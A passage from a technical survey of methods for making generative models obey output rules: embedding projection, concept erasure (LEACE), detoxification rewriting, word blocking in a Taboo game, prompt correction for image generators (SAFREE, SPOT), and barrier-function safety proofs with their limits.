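Some rules don't need a surrogate. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) gives each token a fixed value, such as 1 if it belongs to a required vocabulary and 0 if not, and adjusts the token probabilities at every step so that the total meets a limit. This works for keeping a text on a topic or limiting a molecule's mass. But the total depends only on which tokens appear, so it is the same for "The nurse called the doctor" and "The doctor called the nurse" and cannot express most rules about meaning.

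### An exact rule that a decoder blurred

Image generators allow a cleaner test of how decoding affects a constraint, because a program can check a rule about pixels exactly. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) required pictures of bedrooms to contain a given window at a given place. Its method starts with a region wide enough to include the initial noise and, as the picture forms, shrinks it to the region the constraint allows. At each step, it applies the smallest correction that keeps the picture inside this region. When the generator worked directly on pixels, every picture satisfied the constraint.

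They also tried projecting at every step to enforce a rule that the lower third of the picture should be dark. The picture satisfied the rule but looked as if someone had stuck black tape across the room. In text diffusion, projecting at every step might similarly satisfy a score but spoil the sentence.

The method did not reproduce its exact result with Stable Diffusion v1.5, which generates a vector of 16,384 numbers and decodes it into an image of 786,432 numbers. The team evaluated the same window rule on the decoded image and used the rule's gradient to correct the vector. Something window-like appeared in the right corner, but it was blurred and had the wrong colours. The experiment was preliminary, and the team judged the image by eye.

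In the experiment by Gadginmath and colleagues, the final vector probably never satisfied the rule, because the correction assumes that the image responds almost linearly to small changes in the vector, and a decoder can be far from linear. They attribute the failure to the decoder, which maps many vectors to similar images and adds errors of its own. That cannot be the full explanation, because they evaluated the rule on the decoded image, so any vector that satisfied it would have produced a correct window despite those errors. A text system that tests only P(z) is in a weaker position, since it checks the rule before the decoder adds its errors.

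One remedy proposed for image generation is to steer roughly in the compressed space and make the final correction in the finished image. The equivalent for text would be to decode the corrected vector, encode the resulting text, and change individual words until the new embedding satisfies the constraints.

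## Whether a correction can keep the meaning and obey the rule

Even with a well-placed region and a perfect decoder, a correction can fail because no text both obeys the rule and keeps the meaning. Write m(x, x′) for the change in meaning between a draft x and a rewrite x′, and ε for the largest change the operator will accept. The task has a solution if

m(x, x′) ≤ ε for at least one text x′ that obeys the rule.

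Projection may not find a text that keeps the meaning and obeys the rule, even if one exists. The nearest safe vector, P(z), may lead to a text that obeys the rule but distorts the draft, while a faithful rewrite lies elsewhere in the space.

Whether a solution exists depends mostly on what the rule forbids.

| The rule concerns | Draft | Text that obeys the rule | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
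| Wording | "That idiot of a plumber left the pipe leaking." | "The plumber left the pipe leaking." | The insult |
| Part of the content | "Ms Hart of 14 Elm Road has paid her bill." | "Ms Hart has paid her bill." | The private address |
| The content itself | Instructions for making a poison | A refusal, or a text on another subject | Everything the draft was for |

Which case applies depends on the text as well as the rule. Under the rule about private addresses, the letter about the bill loses little meaning, but "Please deliver the parcel to 14 Elm Road" is useless without the address.

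In the third case, any faithful rewrite of the instructions still tells the reader how to make the poison, so the system has to refuse or change the subject. Projection does not detect this. If the safe region is nonempty and includes its boundary, projection always finds a nearest point in it, and the decoder turns that point into text, perhaps the same instructions with one quantity altered. An operator could have the system refuse whenever the correction moves the embedding farther than some limit, but this would miss instructions just inside the forbidden region, which need only a small move.

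The household chatbot's warning, "Never mix these two cleaners", means the opposite of the draft, "Mix these two cleaners", so it fails badly as a rewrite. It is still the right reply, because the user wanted to know whether mixing them is safe. When the draft is wrong, m should measure how well the new text answers the user, not how closely it follows the draft.

Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, prove a lower limit on how much any safety correction must change a model's output distribution. They study image generators, but the argument applies to any system with random outputs. Suppose a model answers a certain prompt harmfully 60 per cent of the time, and the operator wants at most 10 per cent. The probability of a harmful answer must then fall by at least 0.5. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of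 outputs, so here it must also be at least 0.5. In general, if u is the original risk and τ the permitted one, the distance is at least max(0, u − τ). A prompt whose risk is already below τ needs no change, which is a good reason to leave harmless prompts alone. The limit measures how often the output must differ, not how much its meaning must change. For example, replacing every insulting complaint with a polite version could change every answer while keeping almost all of the meaning.

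### A short step can falsify a text

Adding "not" after "is" in the draft "The plumber is an idiot who left the pipe leaking" may lower its insult score enough to cross the boundary, but the new sentence denies the complaint. Similarly, if a rule forbids doses above 400 mg, changing the 6 to a 4 in "The doctor prescribed 600 mg a day" satisfies the rule but misstates the prescription. A faithful correction would leave the dose out and refer the reader to the label, but that would change far more words.

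Such errors are likely because a sentence and its reversal often have similar embeddings, as with the sentences about withholding and administering a study drug. A correction that stops at the nearest acceptable text will reach a reversal before a thorough paraphrase.

Distance could be measured so that changes to the facts count more than changes of tone. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for rudeness and the second for what the complaint claims. The boundary has the direction w = (0.8, 0.6), perhaps because rude texts in the training data also tended to make stronger claims, and the draft exceeds the limit by 0.5. Ordinary projection subtracts (0.40, 0.30), so it changes the claim three-quarters as much as the rudeness. If squared changes have a weight of 1 in the first number and 9 in the second, the smallest correction changes each number in proportion to its entry in w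 divided by its weight. It subtracts (0.59, 0.05), which removes the same excess and leaves the claim nearly intact. This method works only if the weights are known. A designer could estimate them from pairs of faithful and unfaithful rewrites, but in a real embedding no single number represents the claim.

The damage to the claim depends on how much the forbidden and permitted directions overlap. If their cosine is ρ, a projection that removes an excess e along the forbidden direction also removes eρ from the permitted feature, here 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Some methods delete the forbidden direction completely. According to *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a permitted direction of length 1 then keeps a length of √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.8 for ρ = 0.6 and 0.44 for ρ = 0.9.

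Another linear map deletes the forbidden direction and keeps the permitted one exactly, if the two are not parallel. But it must stretch some other vectors by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 for ρ = 0.9, and magnifies any errors in those directions too.

### The smallest average change that removes a concept

Concept erasure edits a whole collection of vectors so that nobody can tell from them whether the text contained some concept, such as an insult. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives the exact smallest correction that hides the concept from every linear classifier.

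A linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the texts with the concept and the texts without it have different average vectors. If the averages are equal, every linear score has the same average in both groups, and for the usual (convex) training losses, a score that varies around its average can't do better than the average itself. Erasure therefore has to make the two averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible.

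For a concept that is either present or absent, let s be the difference between the two averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the vectors vary. The LEACE formula then reduces to

r(x) = x − s · [sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [sᵀΣ⁻¹s].

Here x is a vector, not a text. Every vector moves along s, the line between the two averages. How far it moves depends on the fraction, which accounts for correlations with other features.

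Suppose the first number in each vector rises with both insults and text length, and the second records only length. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and insulting and polite texts have the same average length. The simplest way to remove the insult is to set the first number to 0. LEACE sets it to 0.8 times the second number, which is the best linear prediction from length. LEACE therefore moves a text at (1.2, 1.0) to (0.8, 1.0), while the simpler method moves it to (0, 1.0). Both methods give insulting and polite texts the same average vector, but the mean squared change is 0.36 with LEACE and 1 with the simpler method.

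An orthogonal projection reaches the nearest point of a given flat surface, but erasure does not fix the surface in advance. It only requires the edit to cancel s, so LEACE can use whichever surface keeps the average change smallest. No other edit that multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant can cancel s with a smaller average change. The same edit is optimal for every way of weighting the directions, so there is no need to find the weights in the previous example.

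However, the guarantee is about averages over a collection, and erasing a concept is not the same as obeying a rule. LEACE moves the polite texts as well as the insulting ones. Afterwards no linear classifier can tell the two groups apart, but that would also be true if every text had become mildly insulting.

The measured damage was small for one concept and very large for another. *LEACE* removed information about gender from embeddings of short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, while the typical gap between its success rates for men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the classifier on the edited vectors raised the gap to 0.158.

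They also erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of several language models. Llama 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas deleting the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. Pythia 6.9B's error rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits, worse than the 2.66 bits obtained by predicting from token frequencies alone. Even the smallest edit that could erase parts of speech severely damaged the models' predictions, because a model can't write without grammar.

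### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups can have the same average and still be distinguishable. If insulting texts have the values −1 and 1 in some direction and polite texts all have 0, both groups average 0 and no linear classifier can separate them, but a classifier that checks whether the value is far from 0 separates them perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a curved boundary still separates two groups of two points after LEACE.

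Also removing a concept's non-linear traces discards more of the vector. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a concept becomes steadily harder to recover as its method keeps fewer dimensions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used artificial data to vary how strongly a useful feature depended on the erased concept. The concept stayed unrecoverable, and features unrelated to it survived almost perfectly. The dependent feature deteriorated as the dependence grew, because keeping all of it would have made the concept recoverable. *LEACE* had already conjectured that no practical method can hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

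In steering, later layers can also restore information that an edit removed. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE at one layer to erase a measure of how extended an object looks. One attention step later, a linear probe explained 90.9 per cent of the variation in that measure, compared with 91.2 per cent without the erasure. LEACE's guarantee covered only the average of the token vectors, so the individual tokens still carried the information, and the attention step reassembled it. The *LEACE* paper avoids this by erasing layer by layer, fitting each edit to the states that the previous edits produce.

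He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some of the damage is unavoidable. Suppose an operator wants to erase insults but still recognise complaints, which make up 60 per cent of the insulting texts and 20 per cent of the polite ones. The operator also wants no linear classifier to be able to detect insults from the edited vectors, whether it is applied to the whole collection, to complaints alone or to other texts alone. Insulting and polite complaints must then have the same average vector, c, and insulting and polite texts of other kinds must share an average, d. Across the whole collection, the insulting texts average 0.6c + 0.4d and the polite ones 0.2c + 0.8d. These two averages must also be equal, and their difference is 0.4(c − d), so c = d and no linear classifier can recognise complaints any more.

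If insults and complaints occur together more or less often than chance, the operator has to give something up. LEACE equalises the averages over the whole collection, so it can lose part of the useful signal and still leave insults detectable among complaints. He et al. tested four image encoders on 85 pairs of facial attributes and found such leftover information in all four. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also finds that leakage can be low overall without being low within each class.

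He and colleagues propose equalising the averages within each class instead. On chest X-rays, where the permitted use was diagnosing a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, this recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE. The edited vectors still reveal whatever the diagnosis implies about the tube. This is a drawback for privacy but hardly matters for enforcement, because a polite complaint obeys the rule even if a reader can guess that its first draft was rude. The experiments used only images, so it is unknown how much the method would recover in text.

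### Removing insults from text

Detoxification, which means rewriting an offensive sentence politely with the same content, is the best-studied example of a rule about wording. TextDetox runs shared tasks, in which many teams solve the same problem on the same data. It ranks them by a joint score,

J = STA × SIM × FL,

where STA measures how non-toxic the output is, SIM its similarity in meaning to the toxic original and FL its fluency, each from 0 to 1. Multiplying prevents a system from making up for a failure on one demand with the other two. An unchanged insult may have perfect similarity and fluency, but its low STA pulls J down.

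In the 2024 task, which covered nine languages, the system that ranked first in the automatic evaluation had a joint score of only 0.52. Human judges gave it 0.74 and ranked it second, according to *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (2024).

The 2025 scores were higher, although the languages and the scoring had changed. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) reports that a large multilingual model with no extra training for the task averaged 0.675, only four places below the team's fine-tuned system. That average would correspond to about 0.88 on each of the three parts if they were equal. Results were much worse in languages with little training data. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes a system that combines a list of toxic words with a classifier that decides which texts need rewriting. It came ninth with 0.612, and removing toxicity more thoroughly reduced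 its similarity somewhat.

These systems rewrite words and do not project embeddings. Their results show that language models can often solve the first case fairly well, but the joint score J has a weakness that a projection system would exploit. Its similarity term, SIM, comes from sentence encoders, which can give a high score to a rewrite that reverses the meaning. Suppose a system turns "That idiot left the pipe leaking" into "He did not leave the pipe leaking", and an encoder gives this a similarity of 0.95. With perfect scores for politeness and fluency, J is 0.95. A faithful rewrite in quite different words, with a similarity of 0.80 and the same perfect scores, gets 0.80.

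In 2025, TextDetox added two language-model judges, one for toxicity and one for content, which compare outputs in pairs. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2026) tested several kinds of automatic measures, including language-model judges, in nine languages. Its proposed measures matched human judgments significantly better than earlier ones.

### Describing a word without the obvious words

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a target word without using any word on a list, and others try to guess it. The game is a useful test of enforcement because the rule is easy to check and the guesses show whether the description conveyed the meaning. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had language models play Taboo with 194 Italian cards and compared three ways of enforcing the list.

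The first method put the forbidden words in the prompt. The second blocked words during generation, either by banning tokens in advance or by deleting a forbidden word once the model completed it and making the model choose again. The third suppressed the forbidden concepts in the hidden states. For each forbidden word, the team found the sparse autoencoder feature that responded to it most strongly. They then averaged the directions of these features and pushed every hidden state at layer 29 away from the average, a fixed correction like activation addition.

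The first two columns of figures are for Gemma 3 4B, which also served as the automatic guesser. The last column combines the results for all the models tested with each method.

| Method | Descriptions that obey the rules | Target among the model's ten best guesses | Humans guessed the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words in the prompt | 91.2% | 11.3% | 23.4% |
| Blocking completed words | 96.4% | 17.0% | 38.1% |
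| Suppressing concepts | 55.7% | 21.1% | 31.0% |

With no list, 34.0 per cent of descriptions happened to obey it, so suppression helped but was by far the least reliable method. (The paper gives 56.7 per cent in another passage.) The comparison puts suppression at a disadvantage, because its prompt did not mention the forbidden words. It also shows how poorly a concept can match a rule about words. A description of honey needs the idea of bees even if the word "bee" is forbidden. Removing the idea would make the description worse, but keeping it makes the word likely to appear.

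Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking pushes the model towards precise paraphrases, while a prompt makes its wording overcautious and vague. The human results fit that explanation but are weak evidence for it. The percentages match 24 correct guesses out of 63, 9 out of 29 and 15 out of 64, so even the gap between the best and worst methods could be chance. All three are far below the 85 per cent that people scored with other people's carefully written descriptions and the 95 per cent they scored with spontaneous ones.

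Even with blocking, some descriptions still broke the rules, mostly by giving away the target word, which no list had banned. Banning tokens in advance could also forbid far more than intended. One card's list included the Italian exclamation "per la miseria". Because "per" and "la" are also everyday words for "for" and "the", the program banned 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and unrelated words that began the same way.

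Prompting worked much better when the model could reason before answering. The larger model, gpt-oss-20b, obeyed the rules in 97.4 per cent of descriptions with reasoning and 72.2 per cent without it.

### Correcting prompts for image generators

Image generators allow the closest comparison between projecting vectors and rewriting words, because both methods can correct the prompt before image generation starts.

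Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, project vectors. They embed a handful of phrases for the forbidden concept and treat every combination of those vectors as a forbidden subspace. To find the words responsible, the method leaves out one token at a time and measures how far the average of the remaining tokens lies from that subspace. If leaving a token out increases the distance by more than 1 per cent over the average for the other tokens, SAFREE replaces that token's vector p with

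P_I (I − P_C) p.

The matrix I − P_C removes the component in the forbidden subspace. P_I then projects the result onto the space spanned by versions of the user's prompt, so that the generator gets input similar to what it normally receives.

The second projection can undo part of the first. Suppose the forbidden direction is (1, 0), the prompt's space is the line through (1, 1), and p = (1, 1). The first projection gives (0, 1), and the second gives (0.5, 0.5), which restores half of the forbidden component. The formula guarantees only that the result is inside the prompt's space, although Yoon and colleagues present it as also free of the forbidden concept. Rescaling a projected embedding to length 1 fails in the same way.

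SAFREE still works fairly well in practice. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut the success rates of five sets of adversarial prompts for nudity from 17.8–98.7 per cent to 3.4–58.5 per cent. On harmless prompts, the score for how well images match their captions barely changed (31.3 to 31.1).

A test with painters' styles shows more damage to neighbouring concepts. When Yoon and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, the share of images in which GPT-4o recognised it fell from 95 to 35 per cent, but its recognition of other famous painters also fell, from 95 to 85 per cent. When they removed the style of a modern artist, Kelly McKernan, images in other artists' styles changed almost as much (a perceptual distance of 0.39) as images in McKernan's (0.40). The other artists mostly remained recognisable, so the images kept their styles but otherwise changed considerably.

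SPOT, the system of Lee and colleagues, projects in a looser sense. Its safe region is a set of prompts rather than vectors, namely those from which the unmodified generator produces harmful images with an average risk of at most τ. For a risky prompt, the ideal correction is the safe prompt whose sentence embedding makes the smallest angle with the original. Nobody can search all prompts, so a language model proposes rewrites and SPOT picks the one with the lowest value of

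angle to the original + α · max(0, estimated risk − τ).

The generator makes an image from the winning prompt, so SPOT never has to turn a vector back into text. A separate model then checks the image itself, and if the image fails, the process starts again.

Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Measure | Unmodified | SAFREE | SPOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate images, CoProV2 prompts | 51% | 9% | 4% |
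| Inappropriate images, I2P prompts | 36% | 9% | 6% |
| Inappropriate images, Unsafe Diffusion prompts | 52% | 11% | 4% |
| Match between image and harmless caption | 33.42 | 31.99 | 33.36 |

Rewriting does better in every row. The gap may partly reflect the settings, since SPOT's developers ran the test and SAFREE loses more on harmless captions here than in its own developers' test. But SPOT has an advantage on harmless prompts because it usually leaves them unchanged. It kept 97.7 per cent of 3,000 harmless captions word for word, while three other rewriting systems kept between 25.9 and 92.4 per cent.

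A true projection also leaves its own output unchanged, and SPOT comes close to this after a few passes. On unsafe prompts, the share it left unchanged was 7.7 per cent on the first pass, 77.9 per cent on the second, when it processed its own output, and 90.6 per cent on the third.

For 3.6 per cent of prompts, no image passed the check within the permitted number of attempts. When this happens, SPOT returns its last attempt even though it failed the check. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the meaning can conflict with the safety limit when the unsafe content is inseparable from what the user wants. A system for text should refuse after repeated failure, since this may indicate the third case.

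### Measuring whether the meaning survived

Comparing the embeddings before and after a correction shows almost nothing about whether the meaning was kept when the same encoder made the correction. In the earlier example with unit vectors, the draft was 37 degrees from the forbidden direction and the correction turned it by 23 degrees, so the cosine between the two vectors is 0.92. Any other draft at 37 degrees gets the same score under that rule, whether the correction removed an insult or reversed a prescription. The score depends only on how far the draft was from the boundary, so it can be calculated before the new text is written.

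SAFREE uses the cosine between the original and projected prompts to decide how many of the generator's steps should use the corrected version. The formula, 10 · σ(1 − cosine), gives 5 steps when the cosine is 1 and about 7 when it is 0, so the number of steps varies little. The control is also circular, because it depends on the same embedding space that may have misrepresented the prompt.

Measuring the decoded text with the same encoder is a little better because it can detect decoding errors, but it still misses differences in meaning that the encoder doesn't capture. If the encoder places "administer" next to "withhold", a reversal from one to the other will count as a small correction and score as faithful. A second encoder helps only where its errors differ from the first's, and most encoders are trained on similar pairs of texts, so their errors may overlap.

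High similarity to the draft isn't always the right goal either. When a rule removes part of the content, a good correction should differ from the draft. If the rule forbids addresses, for example, a letter that keeps the address will score higher than one that leaves it out. It is fairer to compare the correction with a version from which a person has removed only the forbidden part, so that both omissions and invented content count against the system. For instructions, an evaluator can also list the facts that must survive, such as names, quantities and what the reader should or should not do, and check each one separately. The guessing in Taboo is a test of this kind, because it shows whether a reader can still get the point.

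Published evaluations often measure safety on one set of texts and preservation of meaning on another. SPOT's main results use harmful prompts to measure how often images are inappropriate, and harmless captions to measure how well images match the prompt. Most of the harmless captions never changed, so their scores are little evidence of whether the corrected prompts kept their permitted content. The usual tests of steering have the same gap, because they count an incoherent answer to a harmful request as a successful defence.

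### Projecting or asking for a rewrite

Instead of using geometry, an operator could tell a language model, "Remove the insult and keep the complaint." Because the rule is given in words, the model can recognise that changing a negation or a dose changes a fact, and it can replace a whole sentence when a small edit would make it false. It also returns fluent text without a separate decoder. But it can't guarantee that the text will obey the rule or keep the meaning. Gemma broke the rules in almost 9 per cent of its Taboo descriptions even though its prompt listed the forbidden words, and a model may also drop a fact without being asked.

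For a finished text, projection guarantees only that the corrected vector obeys the rule, and the text decoded from that vector may still break it. The detoxification and image results both favour rewriting when the rule concerns wording, although neither comes from a full system that projects a text's embedding and decodes it.

Projection is still faster than rewriting when it acts on hidden states. Rewriting generates the reply again, which roughly doubles the work for any reply that needs correcting, and the user can't see the first draft while the system checks it. BarrierSteer corrects the reply as the model writes it and adds little time.

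A system can also combine the two, roughly as in SPOT. A quick test in embedding space picks out the drafts that may break the rule, and a language model writes several corrections for each. A separate checker discards the corrections that still break the rule, and a judge that had no part in writing them chooses the one that best keeps the permitted content. Several corrections of the complaint about the plumber should pass the checker. Corrections of the poison draft will pass only if they drop the instructions, so the judge should reject them all and the system should refuse.

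## What can be proved and what no region can enforce

A proof that the text a user reads obeys the rule has to establish three things:

1. The vector stays in the safe region, or the correction returns it there.
2. The region matches the rule, so every vector inside it represents a text that the rule permits.
3. The text that comes out keeps the property that the vector had.

If the bank's safe region mistakenly includes some advice about gold, a correction can provably end inside the region and still recommend gold. The reply can also recommend gold if the region is right but the decoder misses its target.

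Most theorems in this field concern only the vector's position. For projection, adding a margin for decoding error extends the guarantee to the text, if that error has a known bound.

### BarrierSteer's theorem

BarrierSteer merges its learned barriers into one function B, and B(h) ≥ 0 means that the hidden state h satisfies all of them. Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected velocity u satisfies ∇B·u + αB ≥ 0. The left-hand term is the rate at which B changes along u, so B cannot fall faster than αB. After one step, it follows that

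B(h′) ≥ B(h)e^(−α).

With α = 0.01, a state with B = 0.2 has a B of at least 0.198 after the step. For a state outside the region, a violation of 0.2 shrinks to 0.198 or less.

The proof requires B to have a continuous gradient, which it does because the networks use smooth activation functions. It also assumes that the hidden state moves smoothly with velocity u for the length of one step, but the real state jumps the whole distance at once.

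After a long jump, the correction can overshoot the region. Let the hidden state be a single number with the permitted range −1 to 1, so that B(h) = 1 − h², and let α = 1. The model jumps from 0 to 3, where B is −8 and its slope is −6. The condition −6u − 8 ≥ 0 requires a velocity u of at most −1.33. BarrierSteer adds −1.33 to the previous state, 0, which puts the corrected state outside the region on the other side. With α = 0.01, the corrected state would be about −0.01, well inside. The theorem therefore holds only for sufficiently short steps, and it does not specify how short they must be.

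The theorem also guarantees that a state inside the region stays there. BarrierSteer does not enforce this part because it corrects a state only after it has crossed the boundary, but the correction still comes before the model picks the next token.

Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer has no worst-case guarantee. They learn the barrier from a finite set of labelled examples, but the number of possible hidden states is enormous, so the barrier will misclassify some of them. Even when it classifies a state correctly, the later layers and the choice of token can turn a state that looks safe into unsafe text.

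### Control through the first token

BarrierSteer's proof replaces the language model with a point that moves exactly as the controller directs. Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025) instead start from the equations of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*. They treat depth as time, so each token's vector flows continuously from the first layer to the last. They add a token before the prompt and let a controller move it freely, while the other tokens follow the model's equations.

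A classifier gives the last token's vector a toxicity score, and h = γ − score must not fall below zero, where γ is the highest score allowed. (In this model, h is a number rather than a hidden state.) The first token has no direct effect on h. It acts through attention, the mechanism by which tokens draw on each other, and this changes only the velocity of the last token. A driver has the same problem, because the brake changes a car's speed and not its position. The controller therefore has to limit the speed of approach as well, using a second quantity:

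h₁ = (rate of change of h) + α(h).

Here α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. If h₁ stays nonnegative, h never falls faster than α(h), so it never crosses zero. With α(h) = 0.5h and h = 0.2, a fall of 0.08 per unit of time gives h₁ = 0.02, which is acceptable. A fall of 0.15 gives h₁ = −0.05, so the state counts as unsafe even though its toxicity score is still within the limit.

Silvestre and colleagues prove that the controller always has a suitable move under two conditions. First, the score must have a nonzero gradient on and beyond the boundary, since otherwise no small movement changes it. Second, moving the first token must be able to push the last token in every direction. They show that the second condition holds for almost every choice of the attention weights. It fails only if a certain determinant, which is an analytic function of the weights, is zero. They find one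 set of weights for which the determinant is not zero, which implies that it can be zero only on a set of volume zero.

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out, however, that "almost every" applies to one state at a time. For any given number y, for example, almost every number a satisfies a ≠ y, yet every a fails at y = a. A particular trained model could likewise lose control at some states, so someone would have to check it over the whole region in which it operates.

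The theorem covers one pass through the layers, which produces one token. The next pass starts from a longer text, and the theorem does not ensure that h and h₁ are again at least zero at its starting state, as they must be. The model also draws each token at random from its probabilities, and a vector with a low toxicity score can still give an offensive word some probability. Silvestre and colleagues leave the design of the controller to others and report no experiments.

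### A strict distance from the boundary

A state can satisfy this condition and still come arbitrarily close to h = 0, where a small error is enough to cross. Singh and colleagues therefore developed a filter, published in October 2026, that keeps h above a margin ε and pushes it back towards a larger target, h_c. It uses a barrier Lyapunov function,

V(h) = ln(h/(h − ε)),

which is small deep inside the safe region and grows without limit as h approaches ε. Whenever V exceeds its value at h_c, the filter makes the excess shrink exponentially at rate β. This gives h a minimum rate of change:

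rate of change of h ≥ β(V(h) − V(h_c))/|V′(h)|.

In their simulation, ε is 0.1, h_c is 0.3 and β is 2. With these values, h must rise by at least 0.10 per unit of time when it is at 0.15, and may fall by up to 0.28 per unit of time when it is at 0.4. They prove that h never drops below the smaller of its starting value and h_c.

Lowering the toxicity limit from γ to γ − ε in the earlier method would also keep h above ε, so the new part is the push back towards h_c.

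The proof depends on a long list of assumptions, which Singh and colleagues set out openly.

- The classifier must be smooth, with continuous second derivatives. A classifier that is not smooth needs a smooth substitute, and if the two scores differ by up to η, the margin shrinks to ε − η.
- The score's gradient must not be zero, and the first token must keep its full influence on the last. A smooth score on a closed surface always has a lowest point with zero gradient, so the proof has to exclude some states, including the least toxic ones. The guarantee ends if the model enters an excluded state.
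- The controller can move the first token by any amount. Near the excluded states, the necessary movement grows without limit.
- The starting state must have h above ε, and h must already be changing at the required rate. A prompt that starts too close to the boundary, or approaches it too fast, has no guarantee.
- The controller acts continuously, whereas a real model has a limited number of separate layers.
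- The equations leave out the random choice of tokens and causal masking, which stops a token from drawing on later ones. Silvestre and colleagues say that their own results also hold with masking.

Singh and colleagues say they make no claims about deployed language models. Their simulation has two tokens that move on a circle. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the toxicity limit was 0.340 with the new filter and 0.080 with the earlier method. Two runs still broke the margin, probably because the software updates the controller in steps. The new filter also pushed the first token about 56 times as hard as the earlier method did. Under a hostile disturbance of up to 0.10, the score crossed the toxicity limit in 18 per cent of runs with the new filter and 55 per cent with the earlier method. With twice the disturbance, the figures were 65 and 78 per cent.

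The table compares these results with two earlier ones. All of them assume that the region matches the rule.

| Result | Does the vector or score stay within the limit? | Does the text inherit the property? |
|---|---|---|
| Projection with a margin for decoding error | Yes | Yes, if someone can bound the error |
| CBF-LLM's token filter | Yes | Yes, because it scores the text itself |
| BarrierSteer | Approximately, for short steps | Not proved |
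| Control through the first token | Yes, in an idealised transformer | Not proved |
| Barrier Lyapunov filter | Yes, with a margin, in the same idealised model | Not proved |

### How many examples it takes to learn a region

Nobody can prove that a region matches a rule such as "Give no investment advice", because the rule has no mathematical definition. But if some polytope does separate the permitted vectors from the forbidden ones, learning theory gives the number of labelled examples needed to find a good approximation of it.

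For t facets and vectors of length at most 1, the number grows roughly as t/γ², according to Gottlieb, Kaufman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning convex polytopes with margin*. Here γ is the distance that every example keeps from the facets. Their argument bounds the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of shapes can label in every possible way. For polytopes with this margin it is at most

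2vt log(3t), where v = (2/γ + 1)².

With 14 facets and a margin of 0.1, v is 441 and the bound is about 67,000, using base-2 logarithms. The standard formula for a learner that fits all its examples then guarantees an error rate of at most 5 per cent after about 30 million examples. Without the margin, v would be the number of dimensions plus one, or 4,097 for hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

These are worst-case figures, and far fewer examples are often enough. For comparison, Tran and colleagues retrained the Safety Polytope on about 2.75 million hidden states per model. But the theory assumes independent examples, and the hidden states of tokens in the same answer are related, so the effective number of examples is much smaller.

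The 5 per cent is also an average over texts that resemble the training examples, but an attacker can search for texts that the region misclassifies.

The polytope can be hard to compute even with enough examples. Gottlieb and colleagues show that finding the smallest polytope that fits the data is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Even approximating it is hard, and in the worst case an efficient method can do little better than give nearly every unsafe example its own facet. Their algorithm uses more facets than necessary, and its running time is the number of examples raised to a power of roughly 1/γ², where γ is the margin. For a margin of 0.1, that power is roughly 100.

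*Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (Patel and Vempala, 2026) gives the best general method so far. The method draws a small set of unsafe examples, then picks a random half-space that contains a large sample of safe examples and excludes the small set. If a single facet of the true polytope excludes the whole small set, the half-space will probably exclude many other unsafe examples too. The method combines many such half-spaces. In n dimensions with k facets and a margin ρ, the small set has √(n log(2/ρ)/log k) examples, which is 68 for 4,096 dimensions, 14 facets and a margin of 0.1. The chance that one facet excludes all 68 can be as low as one in 14⁶⁸, or about one in 10⁷⁸, and the method has to repeat the draw until one does.

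Lower bounds from cryptography and from a standard model of learning show that no algorithm of the usual kind can do much better in the worst case. Real hidden states are evidently easier, since the Safety Polytope classifies about nine in ten test examples correctly on two of its three models. But its training method, the Convex Polytope Machine, relies on heuristics, and Gottlieb and colleagues note that it has no rigorous guarantees on its running time.

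One theorem connects a region to actual safety. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* takes its idea of a polytope from work by Lindner and colleagues (2024) on programs that make sequences of decisions. Here a program is safe if its expected total cost stays within a budget. If the cost is a linear function of some features, any program whose average features are a mixture of those of known safe programs is also safe. These mixtures form a convex region, which justifies using a polytope for averages over a program's whole behaviour. The guarantee does not carry over to the Safety Polytope, which applies the shape to single hidden states and learns it from labels. Even a chatbot that stays within an average budget can write some terrible replies.

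### Limits on filters that judge outputs

Better training could improve a region, but some kinds of filter provably cannot be perfect. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with outputs that are computer programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

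For example, no filter can tell, for every program, whether running it would delete a file. If Q is a program that deletes nothing, we can add a last line that deletes a file. The new program deletes the file only if Q finishes, so a filter that worked on every program would also reveal whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

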